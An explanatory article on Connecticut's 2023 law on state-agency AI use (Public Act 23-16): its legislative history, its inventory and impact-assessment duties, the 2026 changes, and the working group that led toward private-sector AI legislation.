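# Connecticut's 2023 AI law (Public Act 23-16), its working group and the road to SB 2

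## How the 2023 bill came about and changed before passage

Public Act 23-16 is a Connecticut law about the state government's own use of artificial intelligence. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on June 7, 2023. It requires the state to publish a yearly list of the AI systems its agencies use, and it bars agencies from introducing a new system without first assessing whether it will discriminate. Apart from a clause on state contracts, the act places no duties on private companies. It still matters to them because section 5 created a temporary working group and asked it, among other things, how Connecticut should regulate AI in the private sector. The group reported in February 2024, and the senator behind the 2023 act followed with SB 2, a much broader bill aimed at companies. By March 2024, SB 2 included "many, but not all" of the items the group had agreed on, according to the business association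 CBIA in *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024).

### Maroney and the 2022 privacy law

The senator was James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford and Senate chair of the General Law Committee, a joint committee on consumer protection. A year earlier he had led the passage of the state's consumer data privacy law, and the AI bill grew out of it. Section 8 of that law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 22-15* (2022), already required companies to assess any profiling of consumers that carried a foreseeable risk of "unlawful disparate impact". Section 12 required the committee's two chairs to convene a task force on privacy questions, including how to reduce bias in algorithmic decision-making. In an interview for The Day's *Conn. government AI use can have bias, needs greater transparency*, Maroney later traced the AI work to this task force and said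 it had started before ChatGPT came out.

The privacy law exempted the state. From July 2023, companies that profiled their customers would have to check for discriminatory effects, but a state agency using software to assign school places would not. Republicans disliked the exemption as much as Democrats did. David Rutigliano, a senior Republican on the committee, told The Day that the state should follow many of the same rules as private companies.

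Disparate impact, the central harm in both laws, occurs when a rule or tool appears to treat everyone alike but hurts a protected group more than others. Suppose an agency uses software to screen 200 job applicants, 100 under forty and 100 over. The software has no data on age, but it gives higher scores for recent training certificates, which younger applicants hold more often. It passes 60 of the younger applicants and 30 of the older ones, so the older group's pass rate is half the younger group's, though nobody intended it. As a rule of thumb, federal employment regulators have long treated a pass rate below four-fifths of the other group's as a warning sign. Such a gap can still be lawful if the job really demands what the test measures, and the 2023 act covers only "unlawful" disparate impact. In the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Bill That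 Regulates Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Maroney gave similar examples of hiring algorithms that discriminate by age and lending algorithms that charge higher interest by race.

The other idea in the background was the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. This nonbinding guidance set out five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective; they should not discriminate; people should be protected from abusive data practices; people should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them; and people should be able to opt out and reach a human. The duties that the 2023 act placed on agencies mainly address the second principle and, through the public inventory, part of the fourth. The act left the rest to the working group, which had to assess the Blueprint and advise on a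 Connecticut version.

### Where the demand came from

Some of the earliest pressure for the bill came from people who had tried and failed to find out which algorithms the state was using. In 2022, the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic at Yale Law School and the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information published a study of government algorithms. Route Fifty's *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2023) cites the study as part of the reason for the bill. Kelsey Eberly of the clinic told Route Fifty that agencies used these tools "in ways neither the public nor the agencies themselves fully understand".

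Jess Zaccagnino gave the fullest summary of the study in the debate over SB 1103, in *Written Testimony Supporting Senate Bill 1103*, on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut. The Department of Education had placed children in Hartford-area schools with an algorithm first built to match doctors to hospital residencies. The Department of Children and Families had tried an algorithm for spotting child abuse and dropped it after running into problems. The Department of Administrative Services (DAS), which handles state hiring, might have been using one on job applications, but the clinic could not get enough information to tell. Zaccagnino counted "at least three" agencies using algorithms in secret, which goes a little beyond the evidence on DAS, though the uncertainty was also a reason to require an inventory. Venkatachalam (2022), a student at the clinic, had already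 used the clinic's experience with DAS to argue for disclosure laws.

In *The Civil Rights Implications of Algorithms in Connecticut* (2023), the Connecticut Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights then asked the legislature for a state AI bill of rights based on the Blueprint. The committee, whose members included the Democratic state senator Saud Anwar, timed this interim memo for the opening of the 2023 session. It wanted agencies to validate a system before using it, independent auditors to test it afterwards and publish the results, and the legislature to open data on agencies' algorithms to public records requests. It also wanted people harmed by an automated decision to have a way to opt out and to appeal to a human. The committee's chair, David McGuire, told The Day that trade-secret exemptions could shield the government's algorithms from public view.

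The act included two of these requests, the check before use and ongoing review, but it assigned the review to DAS rather than to an independent auditor. It did not include the opt-out, the appeal or the changes to public records law.

Zaccagnino also offered the committee a 2022 Vermont law as a model. It required a state agency to inventory the algorithms used in government and report to the legislature, with an expert council to advise. The first draft of Connecticut's bill had much the same parts.

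The release of ChatGPT in late November 2022 made a slow project urgent. On the day of the Senate vote, Maroney told CT Mirror that opponents of acting now would call the technology "too new", and that in a few years the objection would be that it was "too established" for anyone to change the rules. This is a good argument for an inventory, which is useful however the technology develops, but a weaker one for detailed rules, which may target the wrong systems if a legislature writes them early.

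Industry's interventions were fairly mild. The job-search company Indeed, which matches applicants to employers by algorithm, asked the committee to cover only systems that make a final decision with no human involved, which it called the highest-risk kind. That limit would have excluded many systems, such as an algorithm that ranks 500 applicants so that an official reads only the top 20, even though the ranking effectively rejects the other 480.

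### Three versions of the bill

The legislature's two drafts and the final law differ a great deal but have the same title, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy*, which may be partly why people have confused them.

The General Assembly's raised bill of February 2023 proposed a new Office of Artificial Intelligence within DAS, headed by an AI officer. An agency that wanted to develop, buy or use an automated system would have to give the office 60 days' notice. The office would then have 90 days to check the system for unlawful discrimination and approve or forbid it. If the office did not respond in that time, the agency could go ahead. From July 2025 the office could re-examine systems already in use, and the officer would have to order an immediate stop to any that discriminated or broke the office's procedures.

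This draft applied to systems that helped make a "critical decision", meaning one with a significant effect on a person's access to things like education, work, housing, health care or government benefits. It distinguished a "decision support system", which gave information to an official who then decided, from a "final decision system", which made the decision on its own. The distinction had little practical effect because the same duties applied to both. Under Indeed's proposal, coverage would have depended on it.

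On March 9, the General Law Committee approved a substitute bill that replaced the proposed office with two officials. An AI officer at the Office of Policy and Management (OPM), the governor's budget and planning agency, would write the procedures, and an AI implementation officer at DAS would keep the inventory and receive agencies' notices. A new Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board, with 18 members according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 1103* (2023), would hold public hearings on the draft procedures.

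The substitute weakened some requirements. The first draft had required the office to review a notice, but under the substitute, the implementation officer "may" do so. The AI officer had only to "consider" a long list of safeguards that the first draft had made compulsory. The substitute was stricter about systems already in use. Zaccagnino had complained that the office never had to review them again, and the substitute required a new review at least every two years for any system the implementation officer judged a significant risk.

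Senate Amendment "A", adopted on May 11, struck all of this and supplied the text that became the General Assembly's Public Act 23-16.

| | Raised bill (February) | Committee substitute (March) | Enacted act (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | Office of Artificial Intelligence in DAS, under an AI officer | AI officer at OPM, AI implementation officer at DAS | OPM and DAS, with no new post |
| Systems covered | Automated systems used for critical decisions | The same, with statistical and other data-processing tools added | Any system that employs AI |
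| Branches covered | All three | All three | Executive and judicial |
| Check before use | Review by the office; no answer in 90 days means yes | Optional review by the implementation officer; no answer in 90 days means yes | Impact assessment by the agency itself |
| Who can block a system | The office or its AI officer | The implementation officer | The head of the agency (for the courts, the Chief Court Administrator) |
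| Outside advice | Task force on an AI bill of rights | Standing advisory board and a task force | Temporary working group |

*Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI* (Mahdavi and Ferguson, 2023) calls the act "less ambitious" than the original bill. This is the usual view, and it is right about oversight. In both drafts, someone outside an agency could order the agency to switch off a system. Under the act, the agency judges its own system, and its head decides whether the system would discriminate. DAS must keep assessing systems in use, but the act gives it no express power to stop one.

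In other respects the act is stricter than the substitute. It has no 90-day period after which silence counts as permission, and an agency may not start using a system without an impact assessment. It also drops the "critical decision" test, so it covers even a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. It is less clear whether changing "automated systems" to "artificial intelligence" made the act stricter. The substitute expressly covered tools built on ordinary statistics, which would easily have included a school-matching algorithm of the kind the Yale clinic found. Whether such a tool counts as "artificial intelligence" under the act is debatable.

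The amendment also added the provision that led to SB 2. Under the enacted text, the working group was to make recommendations on "regulation of the use of artificial intelligence in the private sector". The February version had called for a task force to draft an AI bill of rights, and the March version added a study of a possible state department to help agencies adopt AI, but neither version required the task force to propose rules for companies.

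### Why the office and the officers went

Senator Maroney told colleagues that the negotiations had been needed "to make sure that we were able to actually implement the bill", CT Mirror reported. Judging by the budget figures, the difficulty was probably cost and staffing. In March the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2023) put the cost of the committee substitute at about $1.46 million in the first year and $2.15 million in the second and every year after that. OPM would need four more staff and DAS five. The same office's May 12 fiscal note on the amended bill gave only one firm figure, a one-time $100,000 for consultants at OPM.

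Part of that saving rests on the analysts' assumption that the inventory would cost DAS nothing for two years "due to a lack of systems using artificial intelligence". But the bill existed because nobody outside the agencies knew how many such systems there were, and seven weeks earlier the same office had expected DAS to need five people for its share of the work.

The roll calls also suggest that cost was a reason for the changes made in May. On May 8 the Appropriations Committee, which examines bills for their cost, approved the substitute by 45 votes to 8. Three days later the amendment removed the officers, the board and nearly all of the expense. FastDemocracy's record of the bill (2023) shows that all eight members who had voted no, two senators and six representatives, voted yes on the amended bill. They may have had other reasons, but cost is the best available explanation for the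 May changes. It does not explain why the original office had been dropped by March, before the fiscal analysts published any estimate. The Lamont administration, whose departments would have had to do the work, supported the version that went to the Senate floor.

A bill before the 2026 session revived the idea of a central office by proposing, among other measures, an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office (CT Mirror, 2026).

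### The votes, and a common mistake about the act

The General Law Committee had approved the substitute 23 to 0. The Senate passed the amended bill 36 to 0 on May 11, 2023, and the House passed it 149 to 0 on May 30, with two members absent, according to LegiScan's *CT SB01103* (2023). The bill cost little and regulated only the government, which made unanimous support easier to get.

Many accounts of the law include provisions that were dropped before passage. Jason Gavejian of the law firm Jackson Lewis wrote that the signed act provides for an AI officer at OPM and exempts airlines from the privacy law, but those provisions appear only in the committee substitute. Nine months after the signing, MultiState's *Connecticut AI Policy Overview* (2024) still described a 2023 law "establishing an Office of Artificial Intelligence." Akin Gump's *Connecticut Senate Bill 1103* (2023), dated the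 day of the House vote, describes a bill with both the abandoned office and the inventory duties of the amended text.

The mistake probably comes from the summary at the top of LegiScan's page, which reproduces the February draft's statement of purpose. That statement begins with the office, and nobody updated the summary as the bill changed. Maroney's own caucus, the Connecticut Senate Democrats, made the same mistake in a release on the day of the Senate vote. It said the bill would create the office and both officers, hours after the chamber had voted to remove them. The ten-page enacted text is the place to check claims about the act. It creates no AI office, AI officer or standing board.

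## What Public Act 23-16 requires of state agencies and how it has worked

Under the 2023 act, the state must list the AI systems its agencies use, and agencies must check new ones for discrimination. The scope of both duties depends on the act's definition of artificial intelligence, which is very broad.

### What counts as AI

The Connecticut General Assembly wrote the definition as a list of alternatives, so a system has to fit only one of them. It counts as AI if it:

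- performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or learns from experience and improves when exposed to data
- solves tasks that call for abilities like a person's, such as perceiving, planning, learning, communicating or moving things
- is built to think or behave as a person would, or to act rationally, as a software agent or robot does in pursuing a goal
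- is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task

The act's definition of artificial intelligence closely follows one that Congress wrote in 2018 for a military research program. The definition's breadth did little harm there, but in Connecticut, state agencies must inventory and assess every system that fits it.

A spam filter clearly counts as AI because it learns from messages that people have marked as junk. Whether a benefits-fraud score counts depends on how it was built. Software trained on past fraud cases qualifies because it learns from data. A scoring sheet with fixed points, say ten for a mismatched address and twenty for a shared bank account, doesn't learn from data. It might still count as a technique that approximates a cognitive task, since it replaces thinking an investigator would otherwise do, but an agency could reasonably argue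 that it doesn't have to list it.

Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist on the working group, objected that the definition would cover a thermostat. Read literally, it does, because a thermostat senses the temperature and switches on the heating to reach a goal of 68 degrees. The act's list of ways in which a rational system may achieve its goals includes "perception" and ends with "or action", so either is enough. The best reply is that the act's own examples are an "intelligent software agent" and an "embodied robot", and a court would probably hesitate to group a thermostat with them. But the act has no exemption for trivial systems. It also lacks the separate term that the March draft, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 1103* (2023), had for background technology, such as web hosting and data storage, that plays no part in decisions.

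OPM's policy, the State of Connecticut's *AI Responsible Use Framework* (2024), exempts low-risk "commodity products" from the inventory, such as email auto-complete, phone assistants and spam filters. The framework came out on February 1, 2024, the day the act required it. The exemption is sensible, but the act calls for an inventory of "all systems that employ artificial intelligence", and nothing in its text lets OPM omit any. For doubtful cases, the framework lists eight signs of AI, including adaptive behavior and pattern recognition. The more of these a system shows, the more likely it is to be AI. Some of the signs don't help much, such as explainability, where the entry amounts to saying that some AI systems are opaque and others are not.

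### The inventory and the check before use

DAS had to complete its first inventory by December 31, 2023, and must repeat it every year and publish it on the state's open data portal. Each entry needs four pieces of information:

- the system's name and its vendor, if any
- its general capabilities and uses
- whether the agency used it to "independently make, inform or materially support a conclusion, decision or judgment"
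- whether it underwent an impact assessment before implementation

These duties cover the executive branch. According to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2023), that includes any executive agency operation that the General Fund or a special fund pays for. OPM's framework only encourages towns, the legislature and the state's public colleges to follow the same rules.

The impact assessment is the act's main safeguard. OPM's policies had to be "sufficient to ensure" that no system discriminates unlawfully or has an unlawful disparate impact. The list of protected characteristics is long and open-ended, and includes race, disability, national origin and lawful source of income. Since February 1, 2024, an agency may not implement an AI system without first performing an impact assessment under those policies, or if the agency's head determines that the system will discriminate.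 DAS must keep assessing the systems in use.

Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 applications a month but has only enough investigators to examine 100. It wants to buy software that learns from past fraud cases and ranks the applications, so investigators can start at the top.

The agency first files an intake request with the Bureau of Information Technology Solutions (BITS), the part of DAS that runs state technology. The state approves specific uses of a tool, not the tool itself, according to the State of Connecticut's *Considering AI for Your Agency*. Another agency's approval to sort invoices with the same software, for example, does not cover using it to rank benefit applicants. Because ranking applicants is riskier, the agency may also have to fill in a longer questionnaire. A subcommittee of the AI Advisory Group, a body of state officials that began work in spring 2024, then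 reviews high-risk proposals and gives advice, according to the State of Connecticut's *AI Board and Governance*.

The next step is the impact assessment. Say 200 of the 1,000 applicants were born abroad. In a trial run, the software flags the top 100, who include 40 of the foreign-born applicants (20 percent) and 60 of the other 800 (7.5 percent). Whether that is unlawful depends partly on what the investigators find. If they confirm fraud in 20 of the 40 cases and 30 of the 60, the agency can argue that the software is detecting real fraud, though it should still check whether past investigators looked harder at immigrants. If they confirm fraud in only 4 of the 40, most of the foreign-born applicants whose payments the software delays are honest.

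Neither the act nor the framework specifies which of these rates an agency must calculate. The framework prescribes no assessment tool but refers agencies to outside models, including a Canadian questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. Only one of the framework's own 18 prompts directly concerns whether the system seems to disproportionately harm some of the people the agency serves. The agency may do the assessment itself or leave it to a third party or even the vendor.

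The framework has four risk tiers: low, medium, high and severe. A tool that could delay payments to many people would probably count as high risk, so a human would have to keep authority over all consequential decisions. BITS must approve the purchase before the agency can proceed. The contract must rule out discriminatory results and require the vendor to give notice if it later adds AI features. The agency must also verify that the vendor has completed an annual certification "according to PA 23-16", but the act contains no such certification, so it is unclear how an agency could do this.

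The agency can start using the software unless the agency's head finds that the software will discriminate. The software then goes into the inventory, where the answer to the question about decisions should be yes, because a ranking informs the choice of whom to investigate. The agency repeats the assessment every year.

The courts have the same duties under section 3, but they oversee their own compliance entirely. The Judicial Department writes its own policies, publishes its inventory on its website and carries out its own ongoing checks. The Chief Court Administrator has the role of an agency head.

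Section 4 affects private companies only through their contracts with the state. Since October 1, 2023, any contract between a state contracting agency and a business, even for goods such as road salt, must require the business to comply with the applicable parts of the state's data privacy law. This probably adds little to the privacy law, except that a violation can now also be a breach of contract. The impact assessment requirement may affect vendors more. Mahdavi and Ferguson advised companies selling AI to the state to audit their products for discrimination and to be ready to help agencies with their assessments.

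### How strong the duties are

The ban on unassessed systems applies only to systems that an agency implements on or after February 1, 2024. Software already running by then never had to pass an assessment before use, even though existing software was the original concern of the Yale clinic and the ACLU. DAS's ongoing checks do cover this older software.

The agency head's role is another weak point. The act bars a system if the head determines, "in such agency head's discretion", that it will discriminate. It also requires an assessment "to ensure" that the system will not. This could mean that the system must pass the assessment, or only that the agency must carry one out for that purpose. On the second reading, an agency whose assessment found a serious gap could still use the system, as long as its head never made the determination. The first reading fits the act's purpose better, but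 the text does not settle which is correct, partly because it never defines "impact assessment".

The act also does not require anyone to publish the assessment, so the public can learn from the inventory only whether one was done. A resident could file a freedom-of-information request, but the act did not change the state's disclosure exemptions. Maroney said any change to them would have to come from a different committee, according to CT News Junkie's *Shedding Light on Algorithms* (2023).

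The act sets no penalty for leaving a system out of the inventory or for using one without an assessment. Discrimination by state agencies was already illegal, so an applicant wrongly flagged for fraud could still bring a claim under older laws. But the applicant would first need to know that software had ranked the application, and the act gives applicants no right to be told. OPM's framework requires agencies to disclose AI in "external-facing services", which may not include a ranking that only investigators see.

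Officials had a reasonable case for starting with a flexible approach. Mark Raymond, the state's chief information officer, made part of it in Route Fifty's *This state’s ‘unsexy’ AI policy takes transparency to the next level* (2024). He said the state must stop using a system as soon as it detects bias, but warned that this could be "catastrophic" if the system were spell-checking software or the suggested replies in everyone's email. Because the definition is so broad, automatic penalties or shutdowns would affect harmless tools as well as dangerous ones. The act instead lets OPM revise its policies whenever its secretary thinks it necessary, without waiting for the legislature. Raymond also expected the state's purchasing power to help with enforcement, because the state could buy elsewhere if a vendor refused to explain its product.

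The framework restored some of the outside control that the legislature had dropped by requiring agencies to get BITS approval to buy AI. But OPM can remove that requirement as easily as it added it, and elsewhere the framework leaves the final decision on how to proceed to the agency. Neither the act nor the framework states the immediate-stop rule that Raymond described.

Flexibility is also less useful if nobody updates the framework. The framework calls for annual review, but OPM's list of state policies still dates it February 2, 2024, while several other technology policies have dates in 2025 and 2026. Its rules for chatbots still mention Bard, a name Google dropped a week after the framework came out.

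### What the inventories show

The first results suggested that there was little to regulate. Maroney told the Hartford Business Journal, for *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*, that by October 26, 2023, officials had reviewed more than 800 of the about 1,400 applications that agencies used and found five that used AI. He was most concerned about programs that help decide who gets food stamps or unemployment benefits, and less about chatbots.

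DAS seems to have published the first inventory roughly on time. One copy of the portal's entry for the State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory* shows a last update on January 5, 2024. The federal data catalog's entry for the same inventory (2024) gives an issue date of December 24, 2024, and a last change on December 8, 2025. That issue date probably reflects a later edition rather than a year's delay. The entries give no totals, and no figures have turned up for how many systems DAS listed in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories, how many informed decisions or how many had been assessed.

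The State of Connecticut website listed 28 systems in May 2026. Nearly half were ordinary office, design or training software with AI features, such as Microsoft Teams, Canva and Grammarly. All 28 had a "Yes" for impact assessment. Only one, a cybersecurity product, had a "Yes" for decision making.

| System | Agency | What it does | Decision making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Multiple | Detects and responds to cyberattacks | Yes |
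| Kelmar Fraud Index | Treasurer | Looks for fraud in submitted claims | No |
| Azure AI Search | Labor | Searches a data warehouse to identify unemployment claims | No |
| LexisNexis BehavioSec and ThreatMetrix | Multiple | Verify identity and evaluate the risk of fraud | No |
| Pyrra | Secretary of the State | Finds possible election misinformation for two people to review | No |
| Smarter Balanced automated scoring | Education | Scores students' written answers, which teachers can override | No |

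Most of these answers look wrong. The act requires agencies to report whether a system was used to make, inform or materially support a decision, and the web page uses almost the same wording. A tool that finds suspicious posts for two people to review informs their judgment. Agencies seem to have reported only whether the software decides by itself. As a result, a resident looking for the systems that affect decisions about people would find none, although the state was using several tools to look for fraud.

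The 28 positive answers on assessment are also hard to interpret. The act requires the inventory to state whether each system was assessed before implementation, but the column heading is "Impact Assessed". The list includes Microsoft Office 365, which the state had almost certainly been using long before February 2024. Since the inventory does not include the assessments, a "Yes" could mean a thorough test for bias or a few minutes spent on the prompts.

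The list omits the school-placement algorithm that helped prompt the bill, one of the systems critics most wanted to see. If the state still uses the algorithm, it was most likely left out because it follows fixed matching rules and does not learn, so officials may not regard it as AI. The definition of AI may therefore have missed this system, even though it arguably covers a thermostat.

Connecticut shares these problems with other states. According to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026), New York's technology agency would not say how many agencies had submitted AI programs for review, and inventories in other states have been incomplete too.

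### What the 2026 act changes

Governor Lamont signed Public Act 26-15, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), on May 27, 2026. Most of its 74 pages concern companies and online safety, but sections 37 and 38 change the rules for state agencies. Both sections took effect on October 1, 2026, and the first inventory under the new rules is due by December 31.

Section 37 adds three fields to the inventory: the date of the last impact assessment, whether the system has access to residents' personally identifiable information, and its known risks to residents, communities and state employees. The date will show whether agencies repeat their assessments every year. DAS must also set definitions and reporting standards for agencies, which gives it a chance to correct the answers on decision making. But every field, including the original four, now applies only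 "to the extent practicable based on available data", which gives agencies a new excuse to leave fields blank. The section keeps the old definition of AI, under which a thermostat could count.

Section 38 bars agencies, and contractors acting for them, from using AI to deliver public assistance benefits or to perform any function that will materially affect people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare, unless they comply with standards set by OPM and DAS. The restriction applies to using a system, not just introducing one, so it covers software that was already running before February 2024. This closes the 2023 act's gap for older systems in the areas where it mattered most. How much protection this gives will depend on the standards. If OPM and DAS simply carry over the 2024 framework, agencies will still have no required method for measuring discrimination.

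The rule on purchases is a clearer improvement. An agency buying AI must complete an impact assessment, send it to the DAS commissioner and post it on its own website at least 60 days before deployment. Section 38 lets the agency redact personally identifiable information and mentions no other grounds for redaction, such as trade secrets. The benefits agency in the example would have to publish its assessment of the ranking software at least 60 days before using it on any applicant's claim. If the assessment included the 20 percent and 7.5 percent figures, lawyers and advocates could challenge them before the software was used. If the agency built the software itself, the 2023 act would still require an assessment, but the new publication rule would not apply.

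Other weaknesses remain. The agency still assesses its own system, "impact assessment" still has no definition, and neither section states a penalty.

Section 38 also excludes any "cybersecurity tool, data analytics tool or system" where AI is "incidental and not determinative", which could matter a great deal for fraud detection. If the final words qualify all three items, fraud-ranking software is covered, because AI is central to it. If they qualify only "system", every data analytics tool is exempt, and a vendor could easily describe fraud-ranking software as one. The first reading is more plausible, since the second would remove much of the protection the section creates for benefit applicants. OPM and DAS could avoid the argument by stating in their standards that software used to select people for investigation is covered.

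## The AI working group and what its members agreed on

While state agencies prepared their first inventory, a separate body considered what Connecticut should do about AI outside government. Section 5 of the 2023 act created a working group with 21 seats and gave it four tasks:

- recommend best practices for the "ethical and equitable use" of AI in state government
- advise on the AI policies that OPM was writing for agencies
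- assess the White House Blueprint and similar documents, then make recommendations on regulating AI in the private sector and on adopting a Connecticut AI bill of rights
- recommend any other AI legislation

The timetable made it hard for the working group to advise OPM. OPM had to finish its policies by February 1, 2024, and the group's report was due the same day. Members could influence the first version in meetings, but their report could only inform a revision, and OPM doesn't seem to have made one.

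The act required the group to make recommendations about adopting a bill of rights, but it didn't require the legislature to act on them. Route Fifty overstated this when it reported that Lamont had "tasked the legislature with building" one. The act also let the group propose other legislation, so the group could take up subjects such as deepfakes, which have little to do with the discrimination that the rest of the act addresses.

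Under the act, the group ceased to exist when it submitted its report or on February 1, 2024, whichever came later.

### Who had a vote

Only ten of the 21 seats carried a vote, and the Connecticut General Assembly specified who could fill most of them.

| Appointed by | Voting seat |
|---|---|
| Speaker of the House | Someone from an industry that develops AI |
| Senate president pro tempore | Someone from an industry that uses AI |
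| House majority leader | Scholar of technology and the policy around it |
| Senate majority leader | Scholar of government and public policy |
| House minority leader | Someone from a trade association for AI developers |
| Senate minority leader | Someone from a trade association for businesses that use AI |
| House chair of the General Law Committee | Anyone with relevant expertise |
| Senate chair of the General Law Committee | Anyone with relevant expertise |
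| Governor (two seats) | Members of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering |

Industry therefore had at least four of the ten votes. The act reserved none for civil rights groups, consumer advocates or unions, although the ACLU and others had helped bring the law about. The eleven nonvoting members included the officials closest to those interests, among them the attorney general, the head of the Freedom of Information Commission and the director of the state's Commission on Women, Children, Seniors, Equity and Opportunity. The comptroller, the treasurer, the DAS commissioner, the chief data officer and the Chief Court Administrator also had no vote.

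Maroney also could not vote on the recommendations his bill had called for. As Senate chair of the General Law Committee, he could appoint one voting member and help run the meetings.

Under the act, a majority of the voting members present could make a decision if at least half of all voting members attended. A recommendation therefore needed six votes if all ten attended and three if only five did. The four industry members could not block a proposal that the other six supported.

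The act named three chairs: the two chairs of the General Law Committee and the executive director of the Academy of Science and Engineering, a nonprofit the legislature chartered in 1976 to advise the state. In practice, Maroney chaired the group with Nick Donofrio, a retired IBM executive who most likely served as the designee of the academy's director. The act allowed the director to send a designee as a member, but its sentence on the chairs mentions only the director.

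Sources also disagree about who appointed Vahid Behzadan, the University of New Haven computer scientist who made the thermostat objection to the act's definition of AI. The university says Governor Lamont did, but the group's official list names the House majority leader. The list is probably right, because the majority leader's seat was for an academic who studied technology, while the governor's two seats were for academy members.

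### What the group heard

The group held seven meetings and heard from more than 20 speakers, according to CT Mirror. Puffer (2023) reported in *'Eyes Wide Open'* that it had met only twice by the end of October, so the other five meetings took place in the last three months.

U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened the first meeting by saying, "I don't know how these AI algorithms work." That September, he and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed a federal framework under which companies would need a license to develop the most advanced AI models and could be liable for harm their systems caused. CT Mirror describes this framework as the starting point for the group's recommendations. If so, the group moved a long way from it, since CT Mirror's account of the final report doesn't mention licensing.

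Three presentations were more directly relevant to the law Maroney wanted to write. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, spoke about mandatory impact assessments. A mandate would bring it customers, but voluntary testing does have a weakness. A company that looks for discrimination may have to spend money fixing what it finds, while a competitor that never looks avoids that expense.

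Speakers from Washington State discussed how to define an automated decision. The job site Indeed had wanted Connecticut's bill to cover only decisions made without a human, which would have left out software that ranks applicants. A definition that includes any software that informs a decision may cover too much, such as a spreadsheet a landlord uses to add up an applicant's income. Puffer reported that Washington's chief privacy officer also described the state's policies on generative AI.

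Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly and the sponsor of AB 331, gave the third presentation. Her bill would have required companies that built or used automated tools for important decisions, such as hiring and housing, to assess the tools every year and send the assessments to California's Civil Rights Department. AB 331 had stalled in committee in May 2023, so she could offer Connecticut a detailed text but no evidence of how it worked in practice.

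Maroney already had a lighter version in mind. He told the Hartford Business Journal that the group would look at requiring impact assessments from developers and employers, who would "self-certify that they had done the testing." They would not have to register or report the testing, and the attorney general would enforce the rule. This would cost companies less than AB 331 and keep their test results private. It would also make violations harder to find, because the attorney general would probably learn that an employer had skipped the test only after someone complained.

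### The academy's skills study

Maroney told the same paper that he saw more promise than risk in AI, and the group spent a good part of its effort promoting it. The academy surveyed AI-related education in the state, from elementary school through university, and workforce training in the private sector. The group later recommended professional development for teachers, college certificates in AI skills for employees and small businesses, and AI training within existing workforce programs.

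The Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering was in an unusually strong position to shape this part of the report. It ran the survey, supplied one of the chairs and had two of the ten votes reserved for its members. It continued to advise the General Law Committee after the group dissolved. The academy's *An Initial Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes how small businesses in the state saw AI.

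### What members proposed

Individual members also put their positions in writing, and these differed much more than the final recommendations suggest.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wanted Connecticut to delay its legislation until the federal government had finished its guidance. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and Chloe Autio, an independent AI adviser, told CT Mirror that it contained more than 150 directives for federal agencies. There was a decent case for waiting, because a state law passed in spring 2024 might have used different definitions from the federal guidance published that summer, and companies would have had to follow both. But guidance does not bind companies, and Congress had passed no AI law that would. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before agencies had completed all the work it called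 for.

Jinbo Bi, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, wanted producers to assess their AI systems and put them through product trials. The producer knows what data went into a system and can correct a fault for every customer. If 200 employers buy the same hiring software, one good trial by the producer can catch a problem that 200 small personnel departments would probably miss. But a trial cannot show how each employer will use the product. Software that treats older and younger applicants alike when it selects half of them may not do so when an employer selects only the top 5 percent.

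Behzadan worried about overburdening developers and argued that the law should not presume the developer is at fault when an AI system causes harm. The customer may have retrained the system or used it for something the developer had warned against, and the developer of a freely available model may not know who its users are. But an injured person usually has no access to the system and may be unable to prove who was at fault. Presuming the developer is at fault would give the developer, who has far more of the evidence, a reason to produce it.

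Behzadan also proposed that the state provide free safety benchmarks, standard tests that any company could run on its system. These would help small companies that cannot afford consultants and make results comparable, which they rarely are when each company designs its own test. However, the state would have to keep the tests up to date and stop developers from tuning their systems to pass them. The University of New Haven's *Professor’s Artificial Intelligence Expertise Helps to Inform Connecticut State Policy* attributes to Behzadan the concern that well-intentioned AI rules may be misinformed, and benchmarks would produce at least some evidence about which systems cause problems.

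Staff of the Freedom of Information Commission, which hears disputes over access to public records, proposed a public register of model cards. A model card is a short document that states what an AI model is for, what data its developer trained it on and how well it works for different groups of people. Researchers at Google introduced the format in 2018. A reporter could use the register to look up a hiring tool and see, for instance, that it misjudges 4 percent of younger applicants and 11 percent of older ones. Maroney's plan was close to the opposite, since companies would keep their testing private. Companies would probably object that the cards would expose trade secrets. A more basic limitation is that a card describes a model but not how each company uses it, which can determine whether the model discriminates.

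David DesRoches of Quinnipiac University wanted people to have a right to an explanation. Of all these proposals, it would do the most for someone who has already lost a job or an apartment. If a lender's software rejects an applicant because it recorded an income of $24,000 instead of $42,000, an explanation lets the applicant correct the mistake. The idea had precedent, since federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. But individual explanations do little to reveal discrimination, which requires comparing decisions across all applicants. Each of 500 rejected applicants could receive a true and reasonable-sounding explanation without learning that the software had rejected older people at twice the rate of younger ones.

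### What made the final list

By January 29, 2024, three days before the deadline, the group had an agenda of possible recommendations. It listed "Require Impact Assessments" and model cards under "additional items for discussion". Neither is among the consensus recommendations in the final report.

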